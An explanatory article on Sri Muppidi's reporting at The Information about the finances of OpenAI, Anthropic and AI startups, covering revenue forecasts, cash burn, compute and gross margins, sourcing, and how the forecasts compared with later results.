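# Sri Muppidi's Reporting on OpenAI, Anthropic and AI Startups

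## Sri Muppidi's beat and how her stories are sourced

Sri Muppidi is a San Francisco reporter at The Information, a subscription news site on the technology business that Jessica Lessin founded in 2013. In an undated job advertisement, *Reporter, OpenAI*, the company gives its readership as 700,000 active readers. Muppidi writes mainly about the finances of AI companies. She began with startups and the venture capital firms that fund them, and in August 2025 she took on coverage of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Her best-known stories disclose figures the two companies had kept private, including OpenAI's expectation that it would burn $115 billion in cash.

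### Career and beat

Muppidi worked in venture capital before journalism. She studied economics at Stanford, then took a master's degree there in management science and engineering. In 2018, during the master's, she co-founded Wordsmith AI, a startup developing an AI writing tool. She later worked as a product manager at Capchase, a financial technology company, and spent four years as an investor at Emerson Collective and Sierra Ventures. She then held fellowships at The Economist and, after that, Business Insider, where she broke the news of layoffs at Index Ventures, a large venture capital firm, and of several startups' funding rounds. These details come from a staff memo by Amir Efrati, co-executive editor of The Information, published by Talking Biz News, a trade site on business journalism. Her investing experience is relevant to her later work because many of her stories rely on figures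 that companies show to investors.

The Information hired Muppidi in October 2024, and she started on 4 November, so the site's 2023 reporting on OpenAI was by others. Erin Woo was on a team that won an award for coverage of OpenAI in 2023, according to her staff profile, The Information's *Erin Woo*. The oldest stories in Muppidi's archive at The Information date from about November 2024 and include one on the closure of Forward, a healthcare startup, and two on TikTok that she wrote with colleagues.

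Muppidi's change of beat became public on 25 August 2025, when Roush (2025) reported in *Muppidi to cover OpenAI for The Information* that she would cover OpenAI and Anthropic. She was already doing much of that work. In July, she reported alone in The Information that two investment firms, Founders Fund and Dragoneer, had each committed more than $1 billion to an OpenAI deal. She had also reported with Natasha Mascarenhas that investors were floating a deal to value Anthropic at more than $100 billion. On the new beat, she continued to report both alone and with colleagues. She was the only author of an early 2026 story in The Information on Anthropic's higher revenue forecast, and she wrote one on OpenAI's pitch to business customers with Kevin McLaughlin.

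Her position in late 2026 is harder to establish. Her latest known byline is from May 2026, and in August her profile still described her as a reporter who "covers AI". By then, colleagues had begun covering OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 June, Roush (2026) reported in *The Information's Woo moves to the OpenAI beat* that OpenAI was now Woo's primary beat, and Cory Weinberg began covering Anthropic the same month. Jemima McEvoy later took on the OpenAI beat, according to an undated item at Talking Biz News.

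The McEvoy item sits just above, and so came after, the news that The New York Times had hired Weinberg to cover Anthropic. Roush (2026) noted in *NY Times seeks biz reporter to cover AI* that the Times was still advertising for a reporter on OpenAI and Anthropic on 12 August. The McEvoy item also came before one about staff departures, which drew on an article that was out by 22 October, according to Breaker's archive page *Lachlan Cartwright*. McEvoy therefore probably moved between mid-August and late October 2026. These notices all concern Muppidi's colleagues, and they do not show whether she changed subject, kept part of her old one or left the site, or give a reason for any change.

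### The financial terms

AI companies have two large computing costs, training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting it on huge amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. A company pays for training before the model earns anything, while inference costs rise as people use the product.

Annualized revenue is a recent period's revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year. Journalists also call it a run rate or a revenue pace. Cash burn is the cash a company spends beyond what it takes in. A forecast is the company's own estimate of future results.

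Suppose a startup's monthly revenue rises evenly from $2 million in January to $4 million in December, and customers pay immediately. It takes in $36 million over the year, but in December it can report annualized revenue of $48 million, which is twelve times that month's $4 million. If it spent $50 million in cash during the year, its cash burn was $14 million. If it tells investors to expect $90 million in revenue next year, that figure is a forecast.

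For a growing company, annualized revenue is higher than actual revenue over the past year. The latest month is often the better guide to a young business, but annualizing means assuming that later months will bring in the same revenue.

### Stories on startups and venture capital

Soon after she joined, Muppidi, Stephanie Palazzolo and Mascarenhas wrote a story in The Information about investors who doubted that startups' booming AI revenue would last. Much of her 2025 startup coverage relates to the same doubt.

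Glean sells software that searches a company's internal documents and answers employees' questions. In spring 2025 Muppidi, writing alone, reported in The Information that Glean was in funding talks after passing $100 million in annualized revenue. Only the talks were new, because Glean (2025) had announced the revenue milestone on 5 February. Weinberg and Palazzolo then reported on the round in The Information as the valuation neared $7 billion, and Glean later announced that it had raised $150 million in a deal that valued the whole company at $7.2 billion. In December its chief executive, Arvind Jain, told Fortune (2025) that annualized revenue had reached $200 million.

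So the demand was real, although all those revenue figures came from Glean. Glean calls its figure "annual recurring revenue", which suggests subscriptions, but its customers pay according to how much they use the product, so a customer who searches less one month pays less that month. The AI Economy's *Glean Triples Revenue in 15 Months, Surpasses $300 Million ARR* relays TechCrunch's objection that such a model "by definition doesn't have a strictly recurring component".

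In the summer of 2025, Muppidi and Valida Pau reported in The Information that Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI models for businesses, projected $200 million in annualized revenue and had told investors that sales were picking up. According to The Logic's summary of their story, *Cohere projects over US$200M in annualized revenue by year-end*, the projection was for the end of the year, and the company was seeking up to $500 million at a valuation of $6.3 billion. That valuation was about 31 times the projected revenue. For comparison, Muppidi and Drew remarked in *Where AI Valuations Are Cheap* that nobody would call AI deals at 30 times the next year's revenue cheap.

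Cohere seems to have met the target. Sacra's *Cohere* estimates that the company's annualized revenue reached $240 million in 2025, up from $62 million at the end of 2024. Sacra is an outside research firm, and its estimate is no substitute for audited accounts.

Fireworks AI is an inference company that rents computing power to developers who want to run AI models. In July 2025, Muppidi reported in The Information that it was in talks to raise money at a $4 billion valuation, more than seven times its valuation a year before, and that Lightspeed Venture Partners and Index Ventures were in talks to lead the round. *Fireworks AI Raises $250 Million Series C at $4 Billion Valuation* (2025), published that November by the company's law firm, Orrick, confirmed the valuation and listed both firms as leaders of the round, along with a third, Evantic.

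The price was soon out of date, because Fireworks AI raised another $1.5 billion in July 2026 at a valuation of $17.5 billion, according to Orrick's *Fireworks AI Closes Over $1.5 Billion in Series D Funding* (2026).

Muppidi reported in The Information in April 2025 that corporate customers had been slow to buy from AI evaluation startups, although investors liked them. These companies sell tools that test whether an AI model is making things up or giving unsafe answers. Her main example was Weights & Biases, a maker of software for AI developers that CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, had just agreed to buy for more than $1 billion. By December 2024, Weights & Biases had annualized revenue of $50 million, but only 2% of that, or $1 million, came from its evaluation product, Weave. Weave had been on sale for less than a year, so the figure is better evidence of slow early sales than of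 a lasting lack of demand.

Muppidi also wrote about limited partners, the investors, including pension funds, who supply venture capital firms with money. They usually get their money back when a startup goes public or a larger company buys it. She reported in The Information that they had expected a windfall in 2025, but a volatile stock market delayed the listings. Some instead sold their shares in venture funds at a discount, and the funds in turn offered their stakes in startups, sometimes including sought-after companies such as Stripe and Databricks. The valuations in her other stories reflect what eager investors agreed to pay in funding rounds, and an owner who needs cash quickly may have to accept less.

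### What the sources can establish

Most of these stories rely on unnamed sources, and Muppidi describes some as closer to the information than others. For the Weights & Biases figures she cited "two people with direct knowledge of its financials", and for Fireworks she cited "two people familiar with the fundraise". The first description puts the sources close to the accounts. The second could cover an executive, an investor who was bidding for the deal or had turned it down, or an adviser to any of them. Another common description, "a person with knowledge of" the figures, is about as vague. Two sources are better than one, but both may have relied on the same document. Readers have to trust Muppidi and her editors to have judged whether each source was in a position to know.

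Reporters grant sources anonymity because the talks are confidential. Bloomberg's *Fireworks AI In Talks for Funding at $15 Billion Valuation* (2026) says this and warns that the funding was incomplete and the details could change. The round closed two months later at $17.5 billion. A story about talks can therefore be accurate when published and still give a different number from the final one.

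A forecast shown to investors is firmer evidence in one respect, because a company that knowingly misleads investors risks a lawsuit. But it shows only what the company told potential investors, and a company raising money has a strong incentive to choose optimistic assumptions about sales. Internal documents, such as budgets and monthly accounts, are less likely to be sales material. In its job advertisement, The Information already listed OpenAI's "internal projections" of revenue and cash burn among its scoops. Such a document can still be an old draft or one of several scenarios, and its figures may be unaudited. Past revenue in a company's own books deserves more trust than any projection, whoever supplied it.

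Sources may also have something to gain from a disclosure. News that large firms are bidding at $4 billion may attract other bidders, which helps the company and its existing shareholders. A strong revenue forecast helps to justify a high price. A competitor, or an investor who missed the deal, may want a weak number published. The 2% figure for Weave did not obviously help Weights & Biases, so it was probably not promotion. These possible motives don't show who spoke to Muppidi, and a source with a motive may still be telling the truth. They are a reason to give more weight to figures that later records confirm, as happened with Fireworks.

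Muppidi wrote the Glean, Fireworks, evaluation and venture fund stories alone and the Cohere story with Pau. A joint byline doesn't show which reporter obtained which figure, so everyone named on a joint story shares the credit.

Since The Information charges for access, most people learn of its findings secondhand. Reuters, Bloomberg and market news feeds run short summaries of its exclusives. TheFly's *Fireworks AI in talks to raise capital at $4B valuation, Information reports* credited Muppidi by name but made her description of the sources vaguer, changing two people familiar with "the fundraise" to two familiar with "the matter". The Logic asked Cohere for comment and got no immediate reply. Reuters' *Enterprise search app Glean in funding talks after passing $100 million revenue* (2025) consists only of a headline, a link and a notice that the agency had not verified the story and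 "does not vouch for its accuracy".

Such summaries spread a figure without adding evidence for it. A reader who finds the same number at five outlets may be looking at one story based on two unnamed sources. For the Fireworks article, by contrast, Bloomberg's reporters found their own sources and asked Fireworks and Index for comment, which both declined to give.

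## OpenAI's forecasts of revenue and cash burn

Between spring 2025 and April 2026, Muppidi published four stories in The Information about what OpenAI expected to earn and spend. Three give the company's long-range forecast at successive dates, and OpenAI raised both its expected revenue and cash burn at each revision. The fourth covers the consumer subscriptions behind much of that revenue.

### The spring 2025 forecast

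The first story reported that OpenAI forecast revenue of $125 billion in 2029 and $174 billion in 2030, up from about $4 billion in 2024. According to the story's opening lines, which Slashdot reproduced in *OpenAI Forecasts Revenue Topping $125 Billion in 2029*, the figures came from "documents seen by The Information" and OpenAI had given them to some current and potential investors.

Most of OpenAI's revenue then came from ChatGPT subscriptions. By the end of the decade, it expected to earn more from agents, AI programs that carry out tasks for a user, and from other new products. *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion*, published by the AI news site The Decoder, breaks down the $125 billion forecast for 2029. About $50 billion would come from ChatGPT subscriptions, $28 billion from agents and $22 billion from selling developers access to OpenAI's models.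 The remaining $25 billion would come from new products, including ways, not yet decided, to make money from free ChatGPT users.

OpenAI expected to burn $46 billion in cash from 2025 to 2028 and then, in 2029, to take in about $12 billion more than it spent.

### The revisions of September 2025 and February 2026

In September 2025, Muppidi reported in The Information that OpenAI expected to burn $115 billion from 2025 through 2029, about $80 billion more than it had previously forecast. In February 2026, she and Stephanie Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI had raised its revenue forecast for the next five years by about 27% and its expected burn through 2030 by $111 billion. They also reported that the company planned to spend $665 billion on running and training its AI.

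The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* lists the yearly figures behind all three stories. In the table below, a minus sign means cash burn. The last two rows are sums of The Decoder's rounded figures.

| Expected cash flow ($ billion) | Spring 2025 | September 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −7 | −9 | −8 (result) |
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 |
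| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 |
| Total, 2025–2029 | −34 | −116 | −226 |
| Total, 2025–2030 | +7 | −78 | −187 |

The totals match Muppidi's headline numbers to within about $2 billion, and rounding explains the difference. In spring 2025, OpenAI expected that by 2030 it would have recovered all the cash it burned from 2025 on. Less than a year later, it expected to still be $187 billion short by then. Although the forecasts for the earlier years got worse, all three versions have roughly $40 billion in cash coming in during 2030.

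Higher revenue can come with higher burn because OpenAI has to pay for most of its growth, including new data centers, in advance.

The September revision raised expected revenue for 2025 through 2029 from about $307 billion to about $348 billion and expected cash burn by about $80 billion, so planned spending must have risen by roughly $120 billion since the spring. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025) describes where the money would go. Training would cost more than $9 billion in 2025, about $2 billion over budget, and might reach $19 billion in 2026. OpenAI planned to put nearly $100 billion into its own data centers and chips by 2030, hoping to rent less from cloud companies. The Decoder also lists about $20 billion in extra stock pay, which reduces profit but does not directly use cash.

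The February forecast raised expected revenue by 27% over the September version, or about $145 billion over five years, which is more than the increase in expected burn. But almost none of the extra revenue was due soon. Expected revenue stayed at $30 billion for 2026 and rose only from $60 billion to about $62 billion for 2027. Most of the increase was in later years. The forecast for 2030 rose from $200 billion to more than $280 billion, according to Ghaffary's (2026) Bloomberg report, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*. The extra spending, by contrast, began at once and added $30 billion to the expected burn for 2026 and 2027.

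Training accounted for nearly $440 billion of the $665 billion. It would cost $32 billion in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027, more than OpenAI's expected revenue in each of those years. The cost of inference quadrupled in 2025, according to The Decoder, partly because demand exceeded expectations and OpenAI had to buy computing capacity at short notice and at higher prices.

OpenAI has publicly defended spending ahead of revenue. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, argued in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that revenue "directly tracks available compute". Computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Both rose about tenfold, but that doesn't show which caused the other, because a company with more customers will also rent more computers. And two thirds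 of the planned $665 billion was for training models rather than serving paying customers.

### Burn and spending in the retellings

OpenAI's cash burn is much smaller than its total spending. In 2025, OpenAI took in about $13 billion and burned about $8 billion, so it spent roughly $21 billion.

Some retellings of the September story confused cash burn with total spending. In *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029*, Wong (2025) wrote for Bloomberg that OpenAI projected its "spending" might rise to $115 billion, and that it could spend more than $8 billion in 2025. Both figures are cash burn. Adding the $348 billion of expected revenue to the $115 billion gives total spending of about $460 billion through 2029, four times the figure Wong reported. That total is not OpenAI's or Muppidi's, and it is rough because it assumes that customers pay in the year OpenAI records the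 revenue. Wong's summary also put computing costs alone at more than $150 billion from 2025 through 2030, a clue that $115 billion was not total spending.

Jaiswal's Reuters article, *OpenAI expects business to burn $115 billion through 2029, The Information reports*, correctly calls the figure "projected cash burn" and notes that The Information did not cite a source. It gives the expected burn for 2028 as $45 billion, while The Decoder gives $47 billion.

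Like Bloomberg, Muppidi also described the cash burn as spending. A week after she broke the news, she wrote in The Information's Dealmaker column that OpenAI "expects to spend nearly $115 billion between 2025 and 2029". The Decoder made the opposite error when it covered her February story. In its summary box, it called the $665 billion of spending "cumulative cash burn", though that figure is about three times the burn in the article's own table. The body of the article describes the figure correctly.

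The Dealmaker column was about how OpenAI would pay for all this. OpenAI had raised money easily as its costs rose, and a recent sale of employees' shares had valued it at $500 billion. Muppidi argued that needing tens of billions more could push it beyond venture capital and into project financing, or borrowing for a particular project such as a data center. This argument has proved fairly accurate. By February 2026, OpenAI was negotiating a round of more than $100 billion, reportedly with SoftBank, Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that by December it planned to use debt markets too, but it had no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. It was also struggling to close a reduced funding round of $20 billion.

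### The ChatGPT Go forecast

Muppidi reported in The Information on 28 April 2026 that OpenAI expected most subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its main subscription, to move to ChatGPT Go, a newer and cheaper plan with advertising. Plus costs $20 a month, while Go costs $8 in the United States and around $5 in other countries such as India. At the start of 2026, OpenAI forecast that Plus would fall by 80% that year to about 9 million subscribers, while Go would grow to 112 million. It hoped that advertising to more users would bring in more money than Plus had.

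In *OpenAI Projects ChatGPT Plus subscriptions to drop by 80%* (2026), Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter critical of the AI industry, gives starting figures of 44 million Plus subscribers and 3 million Go subscribers in 2025.

Plus would lose 35 million subscribers paying $20 a month, or $700 million in monthly revenue, while Go would gain 109 million subscribers. To replace that revenue without advertising, Go would have to bring in about $6.42 a month from each new subscriber, or $6.25 a month averaged across all 112 million Go subscribers. These estimates are calculated from the forecast figures, and neither Muppidi nor OpenAI published them.

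That is between Go's two prices. If everyone paid either $5 or $8, nearly half of the new subscribers, about 50 million people, would have to pay $8. That is a lot to expect if only Americans pay $8, but more plausible if people in other rich countries pay a similar price. This calculation leaves out discounts, app store fees and any lower foreign prices for Plus. OpenAI also expected subscribers to Pro, its most expensive plan, to double, which would reduce the revenue needed from Go.

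Zitron concluded that even if OpenAI hit its target, it would be $155 million short. His arithmetic is correct if every new Go subscriber pays $5, the lower of the two prices. Those subscribers would bring in $545 million a month, against the $700 million lost. He does not say that the shortfall is monthly; over a year it would be about $1.9 billion. If every new subscriber paid $8, OpenAI would come out $172 million a month ahead.

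He anticipated the replies that some people would pay $8 and that advertising would help, and called neither "substantive". But they seem substantive, because even at $5, advertising would need to add only about $1.42 a month for each new subscriber. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026, although that is another forecast and would include advertising to people who pay nothing.

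Zitron's argument about the number of subscribers is stronger. Go would have to grow about 37-fold in a year, and people who don't sign up bring in no revenue at any price. He also warned that 109 million new subscribers would increase OpenAI's cash burn. Plus subscribers who switch to Go already cost OpenAI money to serve, so they may not add much to its costs. But free users who start paying may well use ChatGPT more, and replacing lost revenue is not enough if costs rise too.

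He also suspected that people might already be leaving Plus, and that OpenAI was presenting the loss of subscribers as a plan. Cancellations in late 2025 could explain the forecast, but the missed targets cannot, because OpenAI made the forecast at the start of the year and missed the targets in the following months.

### The forecasts and the results

OpenAI's forecasts for 2025 were close. It expected revenue of about $13 billion in both the spring and the September versions, and according to The Decoder it took in $13.1 billion. It burned about $8 billion, between the two forecasts of $7 billion and $9 billion. Friar's figure of more than $20 billion for 2025 is annualized revenue, so it isn't comparable with the forecast or with the $13.1 billion, which is revenue for the whole year.

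The forecast of where revenue would come from was less accurate. In spring 2025, OpenAI expected agents to bring in $3 billion that year, the same amount SoftBank planned to spend on OpenAI's agent products annually. By September, OpenAI expected only about $1 billion from agents, and ChatGPT made up the difference. The September forecast also no longer showed agents and new products overtaking ChatGPT, which had been the main claim of Muppidi's first story. It projected $70 billion from ChatGPT in 2029 and $60 billion from the other two combined.

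The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets as Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). ChatGPT had also missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. OpenAI's reply, quoted in Michael West Media's *OpenAI falls short of revenue, user targets* (2026), began "This is ridiculous" and said that its leaders agreed on buying as much computing power as they could. In late July, Palazzolo and Erin Woo confirmed the missed user target, reporting in The Information that ChatGPT was only then nearing a billion weekly users.

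According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, revenue then recovered from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, and annualized revenue reached roughly $50 billion at the end of September. The Journal reported that it was still about $50 billion two months later, some 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relayed that report for Fortune, along with OpenAI's response that annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates annualized revenue.

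Muppidi's colleagues Phoebe Liu, Jemima McEvoy and Valida Pau reported the newest forecast in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. Dina adds the revenue figures. The next table compares these figures with the three earlier forecasts.

| $ billion | Spring 2025 | September 2025 | February 2026 | December 2026 |
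|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2026 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Cash burn in 2026 | 8 | 17 | 25 | 45 |
| Revenue in 2027 | 54 | 60 | 62 | 105 |
| Cash burn in 2027 | 20 | 35 | 57 | 40 |

The $35 billion figure for 2026 is believable. Revenue for the first three quarters adds up to about $22.4 billion, and a fourth quarter at a steady annual rate of $50 billion would add $12.5 billion. OpenAI is therefore likely to beat the 2026 revenue forecast that Muppidi and Palazzolo reported, even though it missed its internal targets, which must have been higher than that forecast.

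Cash burn of $45 billion would be 80% above the February forecast and more than five times the forecast from spring 2025. OpenAI now expects burn to fall slightly in 2027, but only if revenue triples to $105 billion. That would require an average of $8.75 billion a month, more than twice its pace in November.

In May 2026, OpenAI expected to burn about $305 billion from 2026 through 2030, and in July it lowered that to $278 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Stan called the July figure an improvement, but it is still well above the February forecast, which comes to about $179 billion for the same years. Expected revenue for 2030 had also risen again, to $350 billion. OpenAI's burn forecast can fall without a cut in planned construction, because its partners pay for much of the construction and their spending does not count toward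 its burn.

Muppidi's colleague Martin Peers doubted that long-range revenue forecasts mean much. In a 2026 column in The Information, he advised OpenAI to stop giving them to investors, while admitting that they "make for good stories". He cited the investor Jim Chanos, who had suggested that they were perhaps "just guesses". That is too harsh for revenue a year ahead, since the September 2025 forecast for 2026 was only about $5 billion too low. It fits the cash forecasts better, since the September version put the 2026 burn at well under half of what OpenAI now expects.

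## The profit margins and projections of OpenAI and Anthropic

In December 2025, while OpenAI was discussing a funding round of up to $100 billion, Muppidi reported in The Information that the company's compute margin had reached about 70% in October, up from about 52% at the end of 2024 and roughly 35% in January 2024. Compute margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of running AI models for paying users.

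The figures came from one unnamed person "with knowledge of the company's financials". An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not released the figures and declined to comment further, according to Bergen (2025) in *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says*.

The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* reports that the margin rose because OpenAI paid less to rent computing power, made its models cheaper to run and introduced a more expensive subscription. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect higher prices rather than the greater efficiency that Muppidi's headline described.

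### What compute margin leaves out

Compute margin and gross margin differ in the costs that are subtracted from revenue:

- Compute margin = (revenue − cost of running models for paying users) ÷ revenue
- Gross margin = (revenue − all direct costs of providing the product) ÷ revenue

Muppidi reported in a February 2026 Dealmaker column in The Information that OpenAI's gross margin, a standard accounting measure, had fallen to 33% in 2025 from 40% in 2024. OpenAI had forecast 46%. Its compute margin, an internal figure, rose in 2025.

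The cost of serving free ChatGPT users accounts for most of the gap between the two margins. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, cites The Information's reporting that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on running models for paying users in 2025. It puts the cost of free users at around $4 billion more. OpenAI's revenue that year was $13.1 billion. Subtracting the cost of paying users leaves 66% of revenue, a plausible average for a year in which the compute margin rose from 52% to 70%. Subtracting the cost of free users as well leaves 35%, close to the reported gross margin. The figures are consistent with each other, but they all come from The Information.

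Compute margin also leaves out training, staff pay and marketing. It appears to leave out the share of revenue that OpenAI pays to Microsoft, since the definition covers only the costs of running models, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

A company can therefore have a high compute margin and a large loss. Take one with $100 in revenue, a compute margin of 70% and other costs in about the same proportion to revenue as OpenAI's in 2025:

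| Cost | Amount | Left from $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Running models for paying users | $30 | $70 |
| Running models for free users | $30 | $40 |
| Research and development, including training | $150 | −$110 |
| Everything else | $50 | −$160 |

The cost of free users in this example follows Epoch's estimate. The other proportions come from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Zitron described the accounts in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. OpenAI spent $34 billion and had an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Spent $34 Billion in 2025 Against $13 Billion in Revenue* (2026). Particle News puts research and development at $19.18 billion of that spending.

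The same accounts imply that gross margin rose from about 30% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, while Muppidi reported a fall. Direct costs were about $2.6 billion in 2024, on revenue of $3.7 billion, and Particle News puts direct costs at about $7.5 billion for 2025.

The most likely explanation is that the accounts treat the cost of free users differently. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's reported marketing costs for the first half of 2025 included computing for free users. If the audited accounts do the same, the direct costs would consist mainly of $4.5 billion for paying users and Microsoft's share of revenue. At the widely reported rate of 20%, that share would be about $2.6 billion, for a total of $7.1 billion. This total fits well, but the explanation is still an inference. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculates that about 81% of the direct costs went to Microsoft,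 but Microsoft also rents computers to OpenAI, so this figure doesn't separate the revenue share from the rent.

### Which costs to count

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei have suggested that each AI model earns enough to cover its own development. On this view, the companies lose money only because they are already paying for the next, more expensive model.

Sevilla and colleagues tested the claim on everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025. They estimate revenue of $6 billion and inference costs of $4 billion, including free users, for a gross margin of about 30%. Staff, marketing and administration cost another $1.7 billion, which left OpenAI roughly at break-even before research and development. But GPT-5's gross profit of about $2 billion was less than the roughly $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research and development in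 the four months before the model came out, so by this count it did not pay for itself.

The result depends on how much research spending is attributed to GPT-5. Four months is an arbitrary period, as the analysis acknowledges, and some of the research will have helped later models. A model that stayed competitive for a year would also have had more time to earn back its cost.

Sevilla and colleagues leave out Microsoft's revenue share, although standard accounting would include it, because they see it as dividing profits between two companies. That makes sense for judging whether AI models can be profitable, but less sense for judging OpenAI's own finances, since OpenAI doesn't keep that money.

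Epoch's analysis draws on Muppidi's reporting for data, though its reasoning is independent. It calculates OpenAI's inference costs from a reported gross margin of 33%, so its estimate of about 30% can't confirm that figure. Epoch also discloses commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Anthropic's projections

On 4 November 2025, Muppidi reported in The Information that Anthropic thought its revenue could reach $70 billion in 2028, up from nearly $5 billion expected for 2025. It projected $17 billion in cash flow for 2028 and expected to take in more cash than it spent as soon as 2027, three years earlier than OpenAI. Anthropic expected business customers to drive the growth. It expected 2025 revenue from its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, to be about double OpenAI's.

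These were Anthropic's most optimistic forecasts, and Muppidi again relied on one unnamed person. Anthropic had raised them over the summer by roughly 13% to 28%. Earlier in 2025, it had forecast between $12 billion and $34.5 billion in revenue for 2027, according to Reuters' *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027*. TipRanks puts the new 2027 forecast at $38.9 billion, 13% above the old maximum.

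Between 4 and 12 November, Muppidi published a second story in The Information, "Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show". She reported that OpenAI expected to spend about $235 billion on training and running its models from 2025 through 2028. In its optimistic forecast, Anthropic planned to spend less than a third of that, although the two companies expected similar revenue growth.

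According to Aigazine, an AI news site, Anthropic's computing would cost $6 billion in 2025 and $27 billion in 2028, while OpenAI's would rise from $15 billion to $111 billion. A second Aigazine article says that OpenAI's server spending would stay at 110% to 120% of revenue, while Anthropic's would fall from roughly 140% in 2025 to about 50% in 2028. The figures don't quite match, since $27 billion is only 39% of Anthropic's projected 2028 revenue of $70 billion. Anthropic's advantage was still mostly a forecast, because it expected to spend a larger share of its revenue on computing than OpenAI did in 2025.

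Bergen's summary of the December story says that OpenAI had the better compute margin on paid accounts but that Anthropic "has better efficiency on server spending overall". Both can be true, because total server spending includes free users and training. The Decoder puts Anthropic's expected compute margin at 53% by the end of 2025, so serving paying customers would cost it $47 of every $100 in revenue, compared with $30 for OpenAI.

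Suppose OpenAI also spends $30 on free users and $60 on training, for a total of $120. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so it might spend only $3 on free users. If its revenue had grown enough for training to cost $40, its total would be $90. The $3 and $40 are invented, but the example shows how Anthropic could earn less on each paying customer and still spend less on computing overall.

In January 2026, Muppidi reported in The Information that Anthropic had cut its expected 2025 gross margin on sales to businesses and developers from 50% to 40%. The cut was due to higher inference costs, according to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic projected a 40% gross margin from selling AI*. A 40% margin would still have been a large improvement on the 2024 gross margin, which Muppidi's February column put at minus 94%, meaning that Anthropic had direct costs of $194 for every $100 in revenue.

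On 27 January, she reported in The Information that Anthropic had raised its 2026 revenue forecast by 20%, to as much as $18 billion, and now expected $55 billion in 2027. But its costs were growing faster than its revenue, and it had delayed positive cash flow by a year, to 2028. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Dey, 2026, *Anthropic hikes 2026 revenue forecast 20%, The Information reports*).

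### The check against Anthropic's filing

Nine months later, Anthropic published results that can be compared with these forecasts. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, before a planned public share sale, and added third-quarter results the following week.

| | Forecast reported in November 2025 | Forecast reported in January 2026 | Result |
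|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | Close to $5 billion | Not given | Nearly $4.6 billion |
| Revenue in 2026 | $15.2 billion | Up to $18 billion | $33.3 billion in nine months |
| First year of positive cash flow | 2027 | 2028 | Positive in the first nine months of 2026 |

The 2025 revenue figure of "close to $5 billion" was only slightly high. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) reports that Reuters saw a draft of the filing that put revenue at nearly $4.6 billion. TipRanks had given nearly $7 billion in its account of the same forecasts.

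Anthropic's revenue soon exceeded the 2026 forecast of $18 billion. It was $16.3 billion in the first half, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), and $17 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue therefore probably passed the forecast in July. The third-quarter pace, about $68 billion a year, was already close to the $70 billion Anthropic had hoped for in 2028.

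By then Anthropic's revenue projections were much higher. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes annualized revenue of $65 billion as a third of the company's 2028 projection, which implies a projection of nearly $200 billion. Muppidi also wrote a 2026 column titled *How Anthropic Could Hit $100 Billion in Annualized Revenue This Year*. Reaching that level would take about $8.3 billion a month, compared with an average of $5.7 billion in the third quarter.

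The cash flow forecasts were also too pessimistic. Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in net cash in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The company spent $482 million of that on equipment and other long-term assets, leaving about $3.45 billion. Sacra puts operating cash flow for the first nine months at $6.6 billion. The January forecast, which had delayed positive cash flow to 2028, was therefore less accurate than the one it replaced.

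The filing's net loss doesn't contradict this, because $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion Anthropic lost in the first half was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

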